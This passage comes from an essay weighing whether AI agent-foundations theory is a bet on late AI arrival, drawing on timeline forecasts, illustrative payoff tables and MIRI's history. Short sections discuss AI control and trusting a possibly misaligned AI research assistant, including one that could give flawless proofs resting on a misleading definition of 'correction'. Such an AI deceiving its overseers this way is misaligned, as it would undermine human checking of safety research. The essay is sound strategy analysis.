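In a footnote, Levin says that research aimed at late arrival loses value in two ways. Like the master's degree, it is meant for a time when many more people will be working on the problem. It also depends on a guess about what AI and the world around it will look like. A policy graduate can adapt to whatever she finds in 2033, but someone who has spent ten years studying the wrong kind of system has lost most of the benefit.

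Agent theorists would answer the point about guessing by saying that their theory is general, but they are also guessing when they assume that the AI of 2037 will resemble their idealized agents.

Theorists can also question the point about neglectedness. The safety field will probably be much larger in ten years, but if nearly all the newcomers are experimenters and policy specialists, theory will be about as short of people as it is now. If theorists were completely right on both points, the one-third multiplier wouldn't apply to their work. A theory ready at the end of 2036 would then need to be about 2.6 times as useful as work that helps throughout, instead of almost eight times.

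The theorists are probably partly right. Their case is stronger on neglectedness, because few people are entering the subject and some of those already in it are moving to other work. But Levin is right that a researcher preparing for AI that arrives in 2037 knows far less about what it will be like than one preparing for 2028, and so has to guess more.

### Planning for the 30th percentile

Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on each side and reaches a milder conclusion. He accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and more predictable. He also thinks it is easier to start with short-term plans and switch to long-term ones if AI turns out to be late than the reverse. But he notes that some long-term work, such as building a community, can't be rushed at the end.

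His remaining reason for focusing on early arrival, which he calls "firefighting", depends on how likely catastrophe is overall. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance that it arrives late, with a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 6 percentage points of risk and late arrival 4, so most of the danger comes from the less likely scenario. People who care mainly about preventing catastrophe should therefore concentrate on early arrival.

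A very pessimistic person can reach the opposite conclusion. If early arrival almost certainly ends in catastrophe, then AI came late in most of the futures where humanity survives, and effort may achieve more there. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after card players who can win only if certain cards turn up and so play as if they will. Someone who thinks prosaic alignment is nearly hopeless against an AI built in 2028 has this reason to fund theory, even if they think 2028 is the most likely date.

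He gives several other reasons to plan for late arrival:

- Many people in AI safety are at the start of their careers and will have more influence later.
- Some work succeeds only after many steps in sequence, as certain international agreements might, or after years of growth, as a movement does.
- A later US government may be more open to safety regulation than the Trump administration.
- The very best futures may be easier to reach with more time to prepare, although China or another autocracy may also be more likely to lead AI development by then.

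Only the point about sequence helps theory directly, and Delaney doesn't apply it to theory himself.

Ord finds the reasons for focusing on early arrival a bit stronger and suggests planning for perhaps the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. Interpolating between his figures puts this at around 2033. Greenblatt's 30th percentile is early 2029, though his figures are for the automation of AI research. A five-year theory programme would be ready by Ord's date but not by Greenblatt's, and a twelve-year programme would miss both.

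Planning around a single date works poorly for slow projects, however. A twelve-year programme keeps half its value under Ord's distribution, but someone planning only for 2033 would give it no value. Delaney calls his rule very simplistic, agrees with Ord about broad timelines, and says that in theory people should weigh the effects of their actions across every possible date.

Levin's table does roughly that, and it gives early arrival more weight than Delaney does. If the weight is spread evenly within each period, half of the weighted total falls before about the start of 2030. Only about 22% of the unweighted decision importance falls before then, so applying Levin's multipliers amounts to planning around its 22nd percentile.

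Delaney also thinks people should specialise according to their position, even if they all agree on timelines. Staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very early arrival, and high-school students more on late arrival. People best suited to slow work will have to rely on long timelines. An established theorist who would make a mediocre experimenter could accept everything Greenblatt says and still do the most good by staying in theory. That reasoning doesn't apply to a funder deciding whether to train another twenty theorists, because most of those people could still learn to do something else.

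### A factor of ten

Charbel-Raphaël gave the most pessimistic estimate of theory's value under early arrival in a comment on Vladimir_Nesov's post. He thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He agreed that giving a future AI that does research a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than giving it nothing. But if AI is only months or a few years away, deep theory takes time away from experiments on existing systems or from governance, and he was highly skeptical that theory is the best use of that time.

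Charbel-Raphaël doesn't explain how he arrived at the factor of ten, and it weakens the case for theory less than it seems to. In the made-up table, theory is worth 20 if AI arrives late. A tenth of that is 2, twice what the table assumes for early arrival. Using 2 instead raises theory's expected value from 8.6 to 9.2, compared with 7.6 for experiments. With these payoffs, theory is the better bet whenever the chance of late arrival is above one third. For someone who is certain that AI will arrive early, experiments are the better choice by 10 to 2, but this depends on the high value the table gives them. If experiments on current models were worth only 1, theory would still be better.

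Charbel-Raphaël also suspects that theorists believe their work will survive early arrival partly because they have put so much into it. That is a good reason to get estimates of theory's value from other people too. But experimenters have their own motive to believe that future AI will resemble the models they know how to study. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes a bias against slow projects. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete, and they take that regret to mean the decision was bad. Ord grants that early work has the advantage of being more concrete, but he objects to the blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two.

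More worryingly, theory's payoff under early arrival may be negative. Charbel-Raphaël asks how confident anyone can be that agent theory is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, researchers who pass it on to future AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He suggests it might be better to give those systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about research methods or how to check results. Even a small harm could make experiments the better choice. With a 40% chance of late arrival and the table's other payoffs unchanged, this happens once theory's early payoff falls below about −0.7. Whether a flawed theory would do that much harm depends on how readily AI researchers would notice the flaws and discard it.

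## The case that theory's value does not depend on late arrival

In April 2025 Vladimir_Nesov argued that theoretical work that would take people decades could be worth starting even for someone who expects a takeoff within a few years. If AI systems can soon do research themselves, humans only need to take a theory far enough for those systems to continue it. In his view, people who treat theory as a bet on late AI wrongly assume that humans must finish a theory before anyone can use it. He says his argument doesn't crucially depend on giving long timelines much probability.

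Some people in the AI industry now accept the premise that AIs that can do research will exist soon. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Automating AI Research* that he has reluctantly come to believe we are living in the time when AI research will be automated end to end. But AI could automate the engineering of better models before it becomes any good at agent theory. One team that replied to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a question posted in 2026, still found AI almost always useless for anything novel, though the team hadn't finished testing the newest models.

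### What an unfinished theory could do

When AIs do research, the people in charge of them will mostly choose from directions that someone has already described clearly. Each piece of human research changes which directions are available. Nesov thinks people could use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to point a capable AI at a problem. Without an agenda, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study, which is awkward when the research is meant to make AI trustworthy.

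The five-and-ten problem from the first section shows the difference. Someone with no theory could only ask an AI to make agents reason sensibly about their options. Someone who knows the existing work could ask for a definition of "if I had done otherwise" under which an agent that can read its own program takes the ten dollars, and could include the definitions that failed and why. The problem is unsolved in both cases, but the second request is much easier to act on, and the person making it is more likely to recognise a bad answer.

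Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent theory. Interpretability and AI control (preventing an AI from doing damage even if it is trying to) could plausibly be useful soon without any handover. Theory is less likely to be, so if AI arrives early, most of theory's value would have to come from guiding later research. A commenter, Kabir Kumar, suggested that a more accurate title for the post would say that, if timelines are short, the value of long-horizon research is in prompting future AIs.

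The labour that humans save the AI is probably a small part of this value. Suppose a theory needs twelve more years of human work, and AI can do that work ten times as fast. If humans stop now, the AI will need a little over fourteen months. If they continue for two more years, it will need twelve months, so their work will save about ten weeks. Those weeks could matter in a crisis, but the argument is much stronger if the two years of work determine whether anyone gives the AI this problem at all, or keep it from spending a year on the wrong version.

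Another commenter, avturchin, compared theory to research on ageing, where scientists should keep collecting data over many years so that AI can use it later. This comparison favours theory less than it seems to, because even a very capable AI could not collect thirty years of data on ageing in a month, but it might be able to redo thirty years of thinking in that time.

The handover argument could also justify almost any unfinished project. Knight Lee asked whether it extended to ideas as speculative as emulating a human brain without scanning one, and ChristianKl answered that the key was still to distinguish good ideas from bad ones. A funder who accepts the argument still needs a reason to rank agent theory above most other projects.

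Finally, a handover requires a period in which AI can do the research and people can still direct it. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought expects limited time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence. If that happens in 2045, people might be able to use a substantial amount of such labour. The fourteen months in the example may be more than an early, fast takeoff would allow. So the value of a handover depends partly on dates, because takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives later.

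### Who would put AI to work on theory

In the highest-rated reply to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the AI researchers have to pursue the theory. He argued that if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, their AI workforce is unlikely to work on it, and human theorists will probably have wasted their time. There is some hope that the AI will recognise the theory's value unprompted and persuade the leaders, or that it won't need their permission. But Jurkovic thinks theorists should put much of their effort into building credibility and developing a widely accepted account of how their work would help.

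He drew two further lessons. There might be a period when AI is very good at carrying out research but not at managing it, and companies want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI researchers. Theorists with recognisable credentials and good relations with the companies are more likely to get those jobs. They should also postpone projects that need a lot of engineering, since AI will make engineering cheap. (Jurkovic notes that these recommendations can conflict, because a piece of working software may be just what earns a theorist credibility.)

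John Wentworth, an agent theorist, thought Jurkovic was asking a good question but was wrong about who would decide. He argued that no AI company had a large, lasting lead and that the best models didn't stay private for long. If even one leading company kept selling access, theorists could use its models for their own research, whatever the company's leaders thought of that research. Theorists should therefore learn to use AI models for research well, and needn't spend much time winning over executives.

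Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS replied that the companies have an advantage in computing power. Once AI can automate research, he expected them to use much more of that power themselves and sell less of it, which would leave outsiders unable to compete. Finishing a theory faster doesn't help if somebody builds a catastrophic AI first. He concluded that theorists would still need to convince the companies' leaders.

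Wentworth wasn't persuaded, because at least five companies had plenty of computing power and it would be enough for one of them to sell access. Building models and using them take different skills, so developers would have an economic reason to keep selling to others. He also doubted that a shortage of computing power would hold back alignment research at all.

Thane Ruthenis gave several reasons why all the leading companies might nevertheless stop selling access at about the same point. A model extremely useful for cyberwarfare could bring lawsuits and political pressure. A model that can easily run a profitable business might earn its developer more if the developer kept it. Or companies might sell only to large, wealthy customers whose identities they had verified. He also questioned how much comfort theorists should take from small gaps between companies. If progress accelerates, a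 model 90 days behind the best one could be as inferior to it as GPT-2 was to GPT-4. Ruthenis suggested that a company on good terms with both AI developers and safety researchers arrange early access and share it.

Wentworth is right that theorists don't need a company's approval to get some help from AI, and even modest help may be very useful in mathematics. In a slow takeoff that could be enough. In a fast one, Teixeira's point about relative speed and Ruthenis's about the 90 days are both decisive. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a report based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says that new approaches are needed to ensure that scientists can access AI agents, so theorists shouldn't assume they will have access.

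When a reader of Manheim's 2023 defence of theory asked whether language models could speed up theoretical work, he said that general intelligences could help, but that he didn't expect them to help mathematical safety work more than they helped capabilities. He thought it would be a net loss if they became able to do such work, and he preferred a pause. Two years later he strongly agreed with Nesov's post, but not because of anything AI might add to theory.

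### Whether people could rely on the results

A handover also requires people to trust what they get back. The commenter Haiku objected that the AI people want as a research assistant is misaligned, and Kajus called trust in the future AI a big "if". Kumar thought the plan assumed that an AI capable of helping this much would have few goals of its own. Another commenter, TAG, replied that current systems were already like that. This was a fair point about the systems of April 2025, but it gives little assurance about an AI able to finish a theory of agency.

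People or software can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it, which makes mathematics seem like a good subject for an untrusted assistant. But much of the difficulty in agent theory is in the definitions. An AI could give a flawless proof that agents of a certain kind always accept correction, using a definition of "correction" that leaves out the cases people care about. Checking the proof wouldn't reveal the omission. Google DeepMind regards how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy. Validation will be harder where there is no experiment to run.

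The commenter Mis-Understandings concluded that, if AI help is close, the most important things for humans to produce are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. The commenter would keep some topics from AI, such as how to hide things from it and anything hard to explain or judge, because people should probably trust an AI's good faith less than a human researcher's. Manheim thought even these topics were worth investigating with AI, though he accepted that the bar would be higher.

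Alongside his factor of ten, Charbel-Raphaël raised the worry that a wrong theory would entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it. That danger depends on what theorists hand over. A proposed definition of agency could send thousands of AI researchers in the wrong direction if they treat it as settled. A proof that some definition fails is much safer, because it remains true whatever the right definition turns out to be. Much of the existing theory describes failures like the five-and-ten problem, so a cautious theorist would already have plenty to pass on.

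### When AGI arrives early but superintelligence doesn't

In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd described a moratorium that would let weaker AI systems work on the safety of superintelligence under human supervision. Manheim's distinction between two deadlines suggests a similar situation, in which stopgaps would keep AGI in check while the harder problem remained unsolved.

In both cases an early arrival is followed by a long working period. If AGI arrives in 2029 and governments prevent anyone from building superintelligence until 2039, theorists have three years from 2026 to work on their own and then ten with AI help. Even if AI only doubles their pace, they complete 23 years' worth of work by 2039, which is enough for the twenty-year theory that looked like a poor investment in the first section.

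A pause that starts once AI systems are capable would also be better for theorists than one that starts today, since they would have those systems to study and work with. People who worry about other consequences of advanced AI face the same choice of timing. In the discussion of *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems*, one commenter put more emphasis on pausing when AI can significantly speed up work on those problems, while another argued for pausing now, either instead or as well. Researchers would get more done in each year of a later pause, but waiting carries the risk that nobody manages to stop in time.

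James, who was sceptical about theory in a slow takeoff, thought the most persuasive argument for it was that it would help people oversee AI's work, but he hesitated to bet on this. If most of the remaining work applies existing concepts, people who know those concepts can supervise it. If the work needs a series of conceptual breakthroughs that build on one another, the AI may soon be using ideas its overseers can't follow, and today's theory will help less. James didn't know which was more likely, or how quickly people's ability to oversee the work would decline.

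His advice to postpone slow projects makes more sense for a moratorium than for an AI winter, because everyone will know when a moratorium begins. If it were guaranteed to last ten years, a funder could train most of the overseers after it started, but if it lasted only two, the overseers would have to be people who already understood the subject. So although a long moratorium makes theory more valuable, a short one is a better reason to train theorists now.

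The moratorium scenario still requires superintelligence to come late, so it doesn't make theory's value independent of timing. It gives no reason to invest in theory to people who expect AGI to lead to superintelligence within months and think nobody will stop it. Their remaining case for theory is Nesov's argument, with a very short handover.

### Payoffs in four scenarios

The version below of the first section's made-up table divides the 60% chance of arrival before 2035 into three. The late-arrival view appears in its narrow form, which gives theory almost no credit unless transformative AI itself is late. (People who also count slow takeoff or a pause as extra time would be closer to the handover view.)

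| Scenario | Chance | Theory, late-arrival view | Theory, handover view | Experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early and fast | 25% | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Early and slow | 25% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Early, then paused | 10% | 1 | 16 | 10 |
| Late | 40% | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Expected value | | 8.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 |

The 2 is a tenth of theory's late payoff of 20, as Charbel-Raphaël's factor implies. The 8 is based on the assumption that people have a few years to direct AI researchers and check their work. The 16 is a little below the late payoff because some of the work could have waited for the pause.

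On the handover view, theory beats experiments whenever the chance of late arrival is above about 17%, compared with 36% on the late-arrival view (with the three early scenarios in the same proportions). A funder who expects early AI can therefore reasonably support theory. But two thirds of theory's expected value still comes from late arrival, so it's fair to call theory partly a bet on late AI. A funder certain of early arrival would still prefer experiments, unless they thought the chance of a pause was above about 45%.

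Jurkovic's objection changes the result less than one might expect. If there is only an even chance that anyone directs AI at theory before a takeoff, the 2 and the 8 fall to 1.5 and 4.5, and theory needs a 23% chance of late arrival to come out ahead. Removing the pause and moving its 10% to the fast scenario matters slightly more, since theory then needs about 26%.

The two views also favour different spending within theory. A funder counting on late arrival can support a long programme and let the theorists finish it. One who is counting on handing work over to AI should pay for clear statements of open problems, records of failed approaches, and ways to test a proposed definition, and should keep enough theorists in the field to judge what the AI produces. They might also set aside money to buy AI labour. Long but conceptually routine proofs can probably wait, since they are among the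 first things theorists could hand over.

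## The case that other long-term work is a better bet

A funder can expect transformative AI to arrive late and still think that agent theory is a poor way to prepare for it. Theorists have worked on it for more than a decade without giving AI companies a method they can use, and critics doubt that more years of the same work would change this. If AI arrives late, every other slow project would also have more time, so agent theory has to be a better bet than both those projects and experiments on current models.

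### What MIRI tried

MIRI made agent theory its main focus in 2013, after several changes of plan. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent AI would be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided this assumption was wrong. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by MIRI's chief executive Malo Bourgon, the organization turned to alignment around 2003, and from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning.

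In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the programme that followed. They chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered specifically for safety, and that people couldn't safely leave to AI. They expected solutions to help whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred.

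Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealized player that searches the tree of possible games. No computer can search the whole tree, but Soares and Fallenstein say it would be hard to justify confidence in a practical shortcut without first understanding the tree. They wanted to provide the same kind of foundation for intelligence in general.

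The programme did produce results. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) promised a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty, which turned out to be logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against them while risking only a limited amount. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) highlights two later results. In Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider, which is Emmy's predicament in *Embedded Agency*. All three results bear directly on the problems MIRI set out to solve, but none is a design for a safe AI.

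Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, examined five of the results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered its best, with help from technical advisers and eight academics. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress, though MIRI's staff objected that the review left out the one paper they had written with academics in mind. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the advisers also agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That judgement has little bearing on AI that arrives after 2036 or by another route, which is where the argument from late arrival applies. The criticism of MIRI's progress is more damaging because it doesn't depend on when AI arrives.

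Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year despite its reservations, then awarded it $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017).

By then MIRI was shifting its main effort to new projects to find practical foundations for AI other than today's training methods. In 2020 Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that these projects had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, but he had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left. He was not judging agent theory, which a separate team continued to work on.

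MIRI parted with that team in 2024, having put policy and public communication above research. It announced the decision in *MIRI updates*. Soares and Yudkowsky had become pessimistic that the team's work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for over a month and hadn't yet found a grant.

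### Too slow, or unlikely to work at all

MIRI's public explanation is mostly about time. In its end-of-year statement, MIRI (2024) said that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". When Bourgon's colleagues polled most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Someone who expects AGI much later than that could accept MIRI's account and still fund the theorists.

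But MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) also described its growing hope for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. Such a halt would give theorists the time they lacked, so a lack of it can't fully explain why MIRI let them go. A commenter on the announcement made this point and asked why an organisation that wants a pause wouldn't sponsor research to do during it. Someone from MIRI replied that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent theory in particular to keep supporting it, although the person replying thought its existence did more good than harm.

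According to a footnote to Bourgon's update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, another twenty years of work by researchers no smarter than today's wouldn't help much. So unlike the objection that theory is too slow, this one is no weaker if AI arrives late.

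It is hard to tell from the record alone which objection is correct. Suppose that in 2013 two people each gave even odds that researchers could solve the central problems of agent theory at all. One thought that, if the problems were solvable, researchers would have a 10% chance of solving them each year, and the other thought 2%. By 2024, after 11 years without a solution, the first person's probability that the problems are solvable drops to 0.9¹¹ / (0.9¹¹ + 1), or 24%, and the second person's drops to 44%.

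| Yearly chance of success, if the problems are solvable | Chance they are solvable, as of 2024 | Solved within 20 more years | Solved within 40 more years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 24% | 21% | 24% |
| 2% | 44% | 15% | 25% |

If the time available doubles from 20 years to 40, a person who expected quick success raises their estimate of the chance of success by only 3 percentage points, because the failure so far suggests to them that the problems can't be solved. A more patient person raises theirs by about 10 points. The bet on late AI therefore makes most sense to people who never expected theory to succeed quickly.

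How much we should learn from those 11 years also depends on how many people were trying. In the discussion of Bourgon's update, one commenter guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of absolute rest, and Einstein made rapid progress once he dropped it. The commenter thought that alignment could be solved, or at least become much less confusing, within ten years.

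This is a good reason not to give up on the whole subject. But if theorists share the wrong assumptions, giving the same theorists more time may not help. The commenter wanted more people with different starting points, which is a case for funding newcomers.

### Mathematics without experiments

Some critics instead blame theory's slow progress on its methods. Alex Altair, who wrote *Agent foundations*, spends his time reading mathematics, thinking, and trying to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks current models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but need to understand it better. His main precedent is Alan Turing, who in 1936 worked out, without experiments, what a computer can and can't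 do, partly to build better computers.

The top-rated reply, from an anonymous commenter, disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that people find out by experiment whether a piece of mathematics describes anything real. For every model that captures a complicated system, vastly more look similar but miss what matters, and elegance is no guide to which is which. People remember the abstract mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest, so the famous successes make the odds look better than they are. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat theory. Sociologists have long studied happiness, for example, and nobody expects them to find equations for it.

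The commenter then asked why theorists don't test their ideas on existing agents, namely people and current AI models. If a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there seems to be little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. Soares himself expects this AI to be a mess of improvised parts with no clearly separate goal.

In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, a commenter called aysja defended theory with a list of discoveries that began in thought or mathematics:

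- Einstein's thought experiments about whether distant events happen at the same time
- Leo Szilard's proposed answer to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that seems to break the second law of thermodynamics
- Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that the material of heredity would be an "aperiodic crystal"
- Turing machines and information theory

Aysja added that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few successes like these could justify many failures. The critic replied that physicists kept those ideas only after checking them against observations.

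Both are partly right. The list disproves the critic's claim that this approach has always failed, since Turing needed no experiment to show that some problems are beyond any computer. But several other examples started from a puzzle in existing data, and scientists could test most of them fairly soon afterwards. Altair says he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for concrete applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. After a little over three years he didn't have one, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

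Agent theorists have some empirical results. Nate Showell compared agent theory to string theory and said that it makes no testable predictions about present or near-future systems. Wyeth replied that he had predicted language models could, without extra training, do reasonably well at continuing sequences produced by random computer programs, with shorter programs favored, as in AIXI. The models apparently succeeded. Wyeth also mentioned work by Peter Bloem, which he hadn't yet examined. It reportedly found that training a network on such data first makes it better at predicting text.

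These results suggest that part of the mathematics describes something real about language models. But "reasonably well" is an easy test to pass, and Wyeth called the evidence very loose. The results also concern prediction, whereas the danger that motivates agent theory comes from goals and resistance to correction. A comparable success in describing those would be much better evidence.

If the critic is right, extra years help theorists less than almost anyone else. A theorist who doesn't test anything could spend ten more years extending one bad idea, while an experimenter can discard many in that time.

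### Who else could use the extra years

Prosaic alignment is the most obvious alternative to agent theory. When *MIRI's technical research agenda* came out, one commenter doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before there were advanced machines to study. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable. If advanced AI arrives in 2040 and still resembles today's models, experimenters will have had 14 more years of prototypes to study.

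Recruiting and training people depends less on guesses about future technology than agent theory does. As Delaney noted, nobody can rush this kind of work at the end. Starting early also helps because recruits bring in more recruits. If each researcher helps bring in one more every five years, one person who joins in 2026 becomes a group of four by 2036 and sixteen by 2046. The true gain is smaller, because some of the sixteen would have joined anyway, and they need something worthwhile to work on when they arrive, which for some could be agent theory.

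MIRI itself has chosen to focus on policy. If it can't get a halt, it wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field at short notice. More years would allow more attempts at this, and Bourgon thinks early groundwork could prove useful if a serious accident later alarms politicians. He says policy is very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knows of is even less likely to. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed with the focus on policy. She thought MIRI's real strength in the medium to long term was research, and wanted to use its experience with agent theory to support safety standards.

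Campaigners risk losing credibility if AI comes late. One commenter worried that if MIRI insists alignment is very hard and the next few years bring real or apparent progress, people will stop listening to anything else it says about AI.

*My research agenda in agent foundations* expresses the view that an additional person would do more good slowing AI down than working on theory. Its author continues with theory because that is where the author's talent lies.

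Policy and research also depend on each other. Another commenter on *MIRI updates* argued that a year's delay is nearly worthless if nobody does useful alignment research during it, so people should maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of new insights. On that formula, 10% more time is worth as much as a 10% higher rate. Suppose AI is ten years away and there are twenty equally productive theorists. Adding two more would do as much for theory as an extra year. The extra year would also help every other kind of safety research, but funding two theorists is far easier than arranging a worldwide delay.

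Saving the money is the simplest alternative, and it follows from James's advice to put off slow projects. Later donors will know more about what AI looks like, so they will suffer less from nearsightedness. At a 5% return after inflation, a dollar grows to about $1.80 in 12 years. Ord gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving by then, and if the money is useless once it arrives, the expected value is 90 cents. Saving is therefore better if a dollar in 2038 can do at least 11% more good than a dollar today, which seems quite possible. But donors can't use saved money to buy a 2038 researcher twelve years of experience. Savings can also serve a more modest purpose, as when MIRI's reserves helped it go without a formal fundraiser while it reconsidered its strategy.

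Soares and Yudkowsky prefer the slowest option, which is making people more intelligent. They mention uploading, which means running a human mind on a computer, and some supporters hope for children with genes chosen for intelligence. A child born in 2030 would probably not be doing research before about 2050, and under Ord's distribution AI is more likely than not to arrive first, so this plan practically requires a long halt to AI development. A reader of *MIRI updates* worried that such children might feel contempt for ordinary people, or be bullied and come to resent them. Another reader pointed out that if the plan worked, the enhanced researchers would presumably want as much existing theory as possible, so the plan is partly a reason to keep working on theory.

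### Few theorists, and low costs

Recruitment looks like the strongest long-term alternative to agent theory, because it can help with almost any kind of AI and does some good even if AI comes early. It can fill the gap in the made-up table from the first section, with a payoff of 3 if AI arrives before 2035 and 18 if it arrives later.

| Project | Before 2035 (60%) | 2035 or later (40%) | Expected value |
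| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments on current models | 10 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Recruiting and training | 3 | 18 | 9.0 |
| Agent theory | 1 | 20 | 8.6 |

Recruitment ranks first even though theory does more good if AI arrives late. With these payoffs, experiments are the best choice if the chance of late arrival is below one third, recruitment is best between one third and one half, and theory is best above one half. If experiments were the only alternative, theory would be best above 36%.

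Theory's defenders reasonably answer that a project's payoff depends on how many people already work on it. If a large recruitment programme has already reached the most promising students, the 18 might fall to 15 for the next grant, for an expected value of 7.8, and theory would be ahead again. Theory is also cheap, and a small grant in 2024 could have kept in the field an experienced theorist who would take years to replace.

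But a subject can be short of people because those who know it best have lost confidence in it, as happened to some extent at MIRI. A shortage raises the value of another theorist only if the work has a fair chance of succeeding.

Theorists could improve their case by making a prediction that experimenters don't already expect, about how AI models form goals or respond to correction, and publishing it before anyone runs the test. It would also help if researchers with very different starting points arrived at the same definition of an agent, or if engineers used a theorem to find a flaw in a training method. Repeated failures on tests like these would suggest that theory's problem isn't a lack of time. Theory's advantage in recruitment would disappear if most of the people it trains leave safety work or would have entered it anyway.

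## How likely late arrival and slow takeoff are

The tables so far use made-up numbers, including a 40% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2035 or later. Forecasters disagree widely about the real figure. One well-known group now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, while a panel of experts expects AGI around the middle of the century.

### What forecasters expect

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

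AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times in under two years, first later and then earlier. Its *AI 2027* scenario, from early 2025, described AI overtaking people in 2027. By February 2026, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the group judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the pace it had expected, and moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher was about 2030 until November, when it became 2027. These milestones differ, so the dates don't form a single series.

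Others who take the new evidence seriously haven't gone as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the update, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when AI arrives later.

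Some forecasts are much later. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's median date for AGI of 2050, conditional on most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists before 2100. In 2025 Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with around a 30% chance of it happening within 10.

The table shows the chance that AI takes longer to arrive than a theory programme's lead time of 5, 10 or 20 years, counting from late 2026. Asterisks mark straight-line estimates from the forecaster's figures.

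| Forecast | Milestone | More than 5 years | More than 10 years | More than 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without a slowdown | under 35–65% | under 35–65% | under 35–65% |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 80% | 59%* | 46%* |
| Erdil, 2025 | Full automation of remote work | 80%* | 67%* | just under 50%* |
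| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, if most of the panel agree that it exists before 2100 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% |

The rows describe different events, so averaging them would be a mistake. Some entries are only limits. For example, 35–65% is all the probability that Lifland and colleagues leave for 2028 onward, and much of it presumably falls before 2032. The panel's chance of waiting more than five years must be well above its chance of waiting more than 20, but we can't tell by how much from a median alone. Ord's 46% is probably too high, because it comes from spreading 40% of his probability evenly over 88 years.

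Ord's milestone is the closest to transformative AI. His figures and Erdil's both imply that the 40% in the earlier tables is too low, though Erdil's are for a different milestone. Someone who accepted the November forecast would probably choose a figure well below 40%, unless they expected governments or companies to intervene.

### The evidence that AI is close

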